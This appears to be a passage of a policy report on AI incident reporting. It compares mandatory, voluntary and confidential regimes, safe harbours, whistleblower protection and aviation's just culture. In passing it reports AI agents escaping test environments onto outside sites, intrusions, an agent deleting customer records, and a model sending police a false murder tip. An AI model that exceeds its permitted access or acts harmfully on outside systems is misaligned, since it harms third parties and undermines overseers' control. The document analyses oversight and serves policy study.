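OpenAI changed its practice before any of this led to a penalty. On September 16, less than two weeks after the researchers published their findings about the wiki, it described further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Exposure can evidently make a company more open without a fine. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had found what it had left out, and it can change its own framework.

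### The reports nobody has counted

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a count of the AI incident reports it has received. Cal OES describes its confidential portal online but gives no total, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly committee chair who questioned whether anyone was complying with SB 53, said at an August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. A total of zero could mean either that companies were hiding incidents or that nothing had happened that the law covers.

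Companies may also be reporting to one another in private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, could not establish how the companies implement the agreement or how often they use it. If they use it often, the public record understates how much voluntary reporting takes place, but outsiders have no way to check this.

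The largest gap in the record is undisclosed incidents. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had none. Days later, Meta disclosed one, and Gemini's intrusions came to light after that. Several companies have still disclosed nothing comparable. They may have safer models, run fewer risky tests, monitor their tests less or disclose less of what they find. The public evidence does not show which of these explanations apply.

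For the same reason, the nine cases cannot be used to calculate a reporting rate. They include only incidents that became public, and outsiders' findings attract attention mainly when the company has not disclosed them. To measure the rate, an independent auditor could draw a random sample of a developer's logs, count the incidents in it and check how many the developer had reported. The hospital review used patients' records similarly. Auditors would need access to logs that AI companies now share only voluntarily, and companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to share them.

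## Whether a duty to report can be combined with confidentiality

A law that requires a company to file a report cannot easily make the report candid. Critics of mandatory reporting expect companies to file as late as the law allows, say as little as they can and have lawyers write the reports. If they are right, a government has to choose between hearing about every serious incident and getting reports it can learn much from. Denmark and the European Union have tried to avoid that choice in aviation by making reporting compulsory and restricting how the reports can be used.

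### How a report becomes evidence

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records, and the developer had released it even though its engineers had seen the same fault in a test two months earlier. The most useful part of an incident report for other developers would be the account of that test, because they would learn which warning to take seriously. The same account would help the customer's lawyers show negligence, and in an American lawsuit they could demand the report through discovery and quote it in court. A company lawyer reviewing the draft therefore has good reason to cut the account and write that the agent behaved unexpectedly and the company is investigating.

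A voluntary report carries the same risk, but the lawyer can advise the company not to file it. If reporting is mandatory, the lawyer's caution is likely to affect the report's wording instead.

Some evidence suggests that this fear discourages reporting. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as leading reasons for not reporting. In Harper and Helmreich's survey of physicians, 72 per cent said that protection from discovery would make them more likely to report. But the survey measures intentions, and the answers of physicians worried about malpractice suits are only a rough guide to how a company with a legal department would act. The survey supports legal protection in general, but it does not show that a duty to report makes the problem worse.

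A more worrying finding is that firms fearing litigation may deliberately keep less documentation (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods 2023, cited by Wei and Heim). This makes any reporting requirement less useful, because no law can recover an analysis that nobody wrote down. But the threat of lawsuits exists with or without a duty to report, so a voluntary system would have the same problem.

Mandatory reporting can also discourage staff from raising incidents inside a company. Wei and Heim cite two studies, by Weissman and colleagues (2005) and by Wolf and Hughes (2008), to support the view that fear of reprisal affects an organisation's internal reporting when the government requires it to pass on reports with names attached. An engineer may not tell a manager about an incident if the message is likely to end up in a government file. This is probably the best evidence the critics have, because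 a company cannot report incidents that its staff do not disclose to it.

Some compulsory reports are thin simply because the law requires little detail. California's SB 53 requires only a few facts and a short description, so even a company with nothing to fear could comply with two paragraphs. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, notes in its recommended amendments to SB 53 that developers can choose whether to amend their reports, and that the law does not let the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

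Hospitals in New York offer a rough comparison between mandatory and voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, cite an analysis which found that the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, runs a national voluntary system that collected 176 incidents from New York over a similar period. The voluntary system covers only events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which probably explains part of the gap.

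New York's mandatory system was also largely confidential, because state law keeps hospitals' reports out of public-records requests and mostly out of discovery in lawsuits. The state learned enough from the reports to write new rules on surgery on the wrong patient or body part. It recorded 25 such errors in 2002 and 17 in 2003, though a drop that small could be chance.

### Keeping reports out of the news and out of court

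SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records law, so journalists, competitors and plaintiffs cannot get a report just by asking the government for it. The exemption does not stop a court from ordering disclosure or officials from passing the report to state agencies with power over the company.

Yet the Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not authorise officials to share reports with other developers exposed to the same failure, and only arguably lets them share reports with other states. As a result, those who could learn most from a report may not receive it, while developers still face the threat of enforcement. The institute proposes letting the state's emergency office send confidential alerts to developers at risk, publish anonymised findings and share reports with states that offer equivalent protection.

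CIRCIA, the US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, requires companies to report incidents but limits how the reports can be used against them. It exempts these reports from public-records requests and keeps them out of evidence and discovery in lawsuits. The same protection covers drafts and other documents that a company creates solely to prepare a report. In most cases, regulators may not take enforcement action using information they obtained only through the report.

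The protection does not cover records that the company made for other reasons, such as system logs or engineers' messages, so a plaintiff can still obtain those from the company. This limit is sensible because a company could otherwise keep damaging evidence from a court by attaching it to a report. In the example of the deleted records above, the customer could not quote the report but could still ask for the results of the earlier test. CIRCIA's reporting duty is not yet in force, so nobody knows whether companies will write more candidly under it.

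Even CIRCIA's approach cannot help if a company avoids keeping records. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years and to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they do not benefit from failing to look. EU law requires the logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may be too short, because an attacker can corrupt an agent gradually and the logs may be gone before anyone notices. Rules like these preserve logs and other evidence, but a cautious lawyer can still ask engineers to explain the evidence by telephone so that their analysis is not written down.

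The EU offers AI developers much weaker protection than CIRCIA offers infrastructure operators. Under the European Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal explains. Bastians and Herbosch take this to mean that filing a report does not in itself lead to a fine or liability. That removes one reason not to report, but the Commission can still investigate what the report describes, which will concern a developer's lawyers more.

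### Safe harbours

A safe harbour can go further and protect the company from penalties for the incident itself, though proposals differ in how much protection they offer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggests in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that regulation could protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. This would not necessarily protect them from liability for the incident. Bastians and Herbosch describe a broader version, modelled on aviation, that protects whoever reports from sanctions.

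They also suggest a softer version that the EU's AI Office could adopt through guidance. The office would say that it presumes good faith in any provider that reports all its incidents, and that it will concentrate on monitoring such providers instead of punishing them. This could start quickly because it needs no new law. But without access to a provider's logs, the office would have to take the provider's word that it had reported everything.

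IAPS also proposes a financial incentive for companies that commit to reporting voluntarily. They would make a payment before joining and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith. This gives members a reason to keep reporting, but a company that expected embarrassing incidents could decline to join. A law could solve this by making membership compulsory.

All these promises have the same gap as the White House's December memo on cyber threats. A regulator can waive its own penalties, but it cannot stop an injured customer or another government from suing. Only legislation could limit private lawsuits, and that would disadvantage people the AI system had harmed.

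Deciding which failures to forgive is also hard. Aviation schemes usually forgive inadvertent mistakes, but a deliberate decision can lead to an accident that the company never intended. The Hugging Face breach may be an example. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October that two of its employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers took this from *The New York Times*, along with the executives' answer that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the account is right, OpenAI did not intend the breach but had heard that something like it could happen. Extending a safe harbour to such a case would reward the company for ignoring its own staff, but excluding the case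 would give the company a reason to leave the warning out of its report.

GovAI's idea of trying out safe harbours first seems wise, because little is known about how they affect AI companies. A two-year pilot could cover a narrow class of events, such as agents leaving a test environment without causing serious harm. Officials could then assess whether companies reported faster and explained more than before. Someone would also have to check a sample of the companies' logs to find out whether they were still leaving incidents out.

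### De-identification when reporting is compulsory

NASA can destroy the name on an aviation report because it does not need to prove that the author reported. The operator of a mandatory system has to know which company filed, and when, to enforce the deadline. It can remove names from the version it shares, but it must keep a record linking each company to its failures. Wei and Heim found that mandatory systems for companies are usually either open or confidential, and seldom anonymous.

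Confidential details are harder to remove from the shared version of a report when the incident involves an AI agent. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts to work out what information investigators would need to understand an attack on an agent. A full description may include the agent's permissions, memory, tools, connections to other agents and the messages they exchanged. Any of these could contain customers' personal data or reveal how the company built its product. If the host removes them all, other developers may be unable to tell what went wrong.

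The experts also warned of data leaks and of attacks on the reporting infrastructure. If a host stored detailed reports from every leading developer, someone who stole them could learn about weaknesses that some developers had not yet fixed. A legal promise of confidentiality would not prevent such a theft. The host would have to limit what it collected and keep the most sensitive material on separate systems, which would slow its analysts' work.

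### Protecting employees

Employees need a different kind of protection, because their employer is the most likely to punish them. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how uncertain employees' position is. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026 that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three published an open letter on October 8, and OpenAI responded the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

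OpenAI said an investigation found that the three dismissed researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator that OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was part of his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all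 three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after checking their personal phones and finding that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. The public evidence does not show which account is right, and the deleted messages may make it hard for either side to prove its case. The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

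Existing law might not have protected them even if their account is accurate. SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group who qualify. The law bars retaliation against these employees for disclosing a serious danger or a breach of the law, but only if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. METR and Redwood Research are none of these.

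California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects employees who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of the law. But a near miss may not violate any law, so an engineer who reported that a test environment was badly sealed could fall outside both statutes.

Employees who report incidents would be much easier to protect if the law designated one body to receive the reports, whichever body it was. Companies have legitimate reasons to control who sees customers' data and the details of their models, so no law is likely to protect an employee who sends them to any outsider who seems trustworthy. But a law could protect every employee and contractor who reports to the designated body, and override any confidentiality agreement that forbids it. Employees would then know in advance where they could safely report. An employer could still dismiss them on another pretext,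 so the law would also need to say who has to prove the real reason.

### Compulsory and confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation offers the best test of whether people can be required to report and still be candid. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law. Denmark then changed its aviation law to make reporting compulsory, require the authorities to keep reports confidential, and promise not to prosecute or discipline people on the basis of what they reported. The promise applied only to those who reported within 72 hours and did not cover accidents, sabotage or mistakes made under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

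According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, Denmark's air traffic control service received about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. Reports of the most serious events, in which aircraft came too close together, increased less, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

The smaller increase is more informative because it covers the same kind of event before and after. If such events were about as common in both periods, controllers had previously failed to report at least half of them. Denmark introduced the duty, the immunity and the confidentiality together, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. They also don't measure how frank the reports were. Still, reports would not have increased if compulsion had frightened people into silence.

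The EU extended the same idea to its whole aviation industry with Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed types of event within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. Anyone can report other events voluntarily, and both kinds of report receive similar protection.

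The regulation also requires organisations to follow up on their first reports. An organisation that identifies an actual or potential safety risk must normally send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the report and its final results within three months. The first report can therefore be short without leaving the authority permanently uninformed, as can happen under California's system.

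Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame, and employers may not punish staff for what they report. Member states also may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learn about only from a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Aviation specialists call this approach "just culture".

The protection is incomplete because it leaves national criminal law in place. A prosecutor who learns of an incident may still bring charges, and what counts as recklessness may become clear only in court. Under the regulation, aviation authorities and prosecutors are to agree in advance on how to handle such cases. An AI law would need a similar agreement among many more agencies.

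The aviation rules also mainly protect individuals, whereas AI reporting laws place the duty on companies. A controller who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a job or a licence, and the state can remove both fears. An AI company mainly fears how customers, investors and plaintiffs will react. Airlines share these fears, but a report adds less to their liability because international rules already make them pay for passengers' deaths and injuries in an accident, up to a set amount, without proof of fault. Plaintiffs suing an AI company will usually have to prove fault, so a frank report could help them far more.

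Aviation shows that employees can be candid under a duty to report, but it is weaker evidence that companies would be. An AI law could require staff to report serious events internally and protect them when they do. The company's own report would then be based on statements from people who had less reason to hide what happened.

### CSET's combined system

Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, concluded that the United States should combine mandatory, voluntary and public reporting because each misses something on its own. In their proposal, companies would have to report defined types of incident, and companies and individuals could report anything else voluntarily. A separate channel would let members of the public report harm they had experienced, with particular attention to the groups that biased systems affect most. They thought that adding a voluntary channel might also reduce opposition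 to mandatory reporting.

Under the proposed "federated" system, one national authority would set minimum requirements for what every report contains, and different agencies could adapt them to their own fields. CSET's follow-up work in 2025 set out the contents of a mandatory report and suggested that voluntary and public channels use the same template, so that an analyst could compare a hospital's report with a bank's.

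Hospital reporting shows why the common template matters. The National Quality Forum, a non-profit, publishes a standard list of serious events, and more than half of US states base mandatory reporting on it. But some states changed the list and others used it only as a starting point, so nobody can reliably combine their data into national figures. For AI incidents, California, New York and Illinois have so far avoided this problem by using essentially the same definition.

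Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents. The agency would find the root cause and recommend changes, and companies would have to design their systems to record the data it needed. CSET repeated the recommendation in 2025 because a company may not know the most important facts when it first reports. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* that CSET was still urging mandatory reporting that November.

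This investigator would establish the facts itself, so a cautious first report would do less damage. But under the proposal the agency would also help hold companies accountable, which could make engineers less willing to talk to it. Wei and Heim advise building separate systems for learning and accountability. Applied here, that would mean the agency could investigate without assigning blame, while a regulator gathered its own evidence for any penalty.

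### Three events, three kinds of protection

CSET's framework does not specify which bodies should receive the reports. The table shows one way to complete the framework with hosts, deadlines and protections already in use or under discussion, though no country has this system.

| Event | Host | Deadline | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent controlling factory machinery kills a worker | A regulator, which alerts the independent investigators | Ten days for the developer; 24 hours if others are in danger | Courts may not admit the report as evidence, but penalties and lawsuits remain possible |
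| A model sends police a false tip about a murder | A single intake desk, which informs the police | 72 hours after discovery | No fine based on a timely, honest report; the public summary omits the company's name |
| Engineers find that a supposedly sealed test environment was connected to the internet, before any agent used the connection | A neutral operator | None, but reporting within ten days earns protection | No use in court or enforcement; the host deletes names after any follow-up |

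The death calls for the most accountability, so the host needs the power to punish. The EU would require a report within ten days, and California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger would apply if the same agent were running machines elsewhere. Existing law would also require the worker's employer to telephone the federal workplace safety agency within eight hours. Investigators could compel the developer to hand over its logs, and the worker's family could seek the same logs in court. The developer's only protection would be that its own early account could not be quoted against it.

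The false tip shows that reports cannot be kept confidential from the victim. Philadelphia's police would need to know which company had sent the tip so that they could ask it whether there were other false tips. Anthropic informed them six days later than a deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have required.

Whether this report should be compulsory depends on how the law defines an incident. If the law counted only events that caused harm, the tip would probably belong in the voluntary channel. Anthropic might have used that channel, but a more secretive company might not have. A rule that covered any unauthorised submission to an outside system would avoid the argument about harm. The public channel could also help with incidents like this one. It would have given the independent researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki an official place to send their evidence.

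In the case of the badly sealed test environment, there is no victim to inform, and learning from the incident matters most. The engineer who found the connection could report it without the company's permission, much as a pilot can report to NASA. The neutral operator could then warn other developers to check for the same fault. The Institute for Law & AI, like GovAI, would legally require companies to report near misses. A legislature that agreed could still have those reports sent to the neutral operator with the same protections, as Denmark did for less serious aviation incidents. Mandatory reports would give a better idea of how often test environments fail, but the operator would have to keep companies' names long enough to check that they had complied.

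### What the combination would cost

Three channels mean more staff, more forms and more chances to send a report to the wrong place. Aviation manages with even more channels. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, from pilots to airport employees, according to Wei and Heim. But each programme serves people with a particular job, who can learn which one to use. An AI developer would have to choose a channel based on the type of event, which it may not know for weeks.

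Deadlines could be just as confusing. In cybersecurity, Dixon and Frase list reporting deadlines of one hour for federal civilian agencies, 36 hours for banks and 72 hours for credit unions. If an AI agent disrupted a bank, the bank's deadline and the developer's could start at different times, and the two companies might give different accounts before either knew what had happened. The EU already has a similar problem with where reports go. Providers of high-risk AI systems normally report to national authorities, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that a provider whose system runs on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead. Reports about two similar products could therefore go to different bodies because one company built its own model and the other bought one.

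The hosts would also have to share information without breaking their promises of confidentiality. If the regulator could search the neutral operator's files, engineers would treat a report to the operator as a report to the regulator. Without that access, the regulator might not see a pattern of near misses that preceded a death. De-identified summaries are a workable compromise for sharing general lessons, but the regulator could not use them to decide which company to inspect.

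The most serious drawback is that companies would try to get the most protective treatment. A developer whose agent had entered another company's network might report the event to the neutral operator as a near miss in testing. The developer could later argue that the authorities had learned of the event only through a protected report. Companies have exploited such boundaries before, including the exemption for encrypted data in state breach laws.

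Lawmakers could make compulsory reporting harder to avoid by defining the incidents it covers using facts that outsiders can check, such as whether anyone died or whether an agent entered a system without permission. They could also specify that a voluntary report never satisfies a compulsory duty, and that protection covers the report but not the underlying records. A company would then gain little by filing a voluntary report in place of a compulsory one.

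The neutral operator would still have to decide how to handle a report that should have gone to the regulator. It could forward the report with the author's name attached, as NASA did with accidents and crimes. But reportable AI incidents would be harder to recognize than a plane crash, and engineers who feared a misjudgement might stop reporting. The operator could instead tell the author to file with the regulator within a few days. That would preserve more trust, but the regulator would remain uninformed if the author did nothing.
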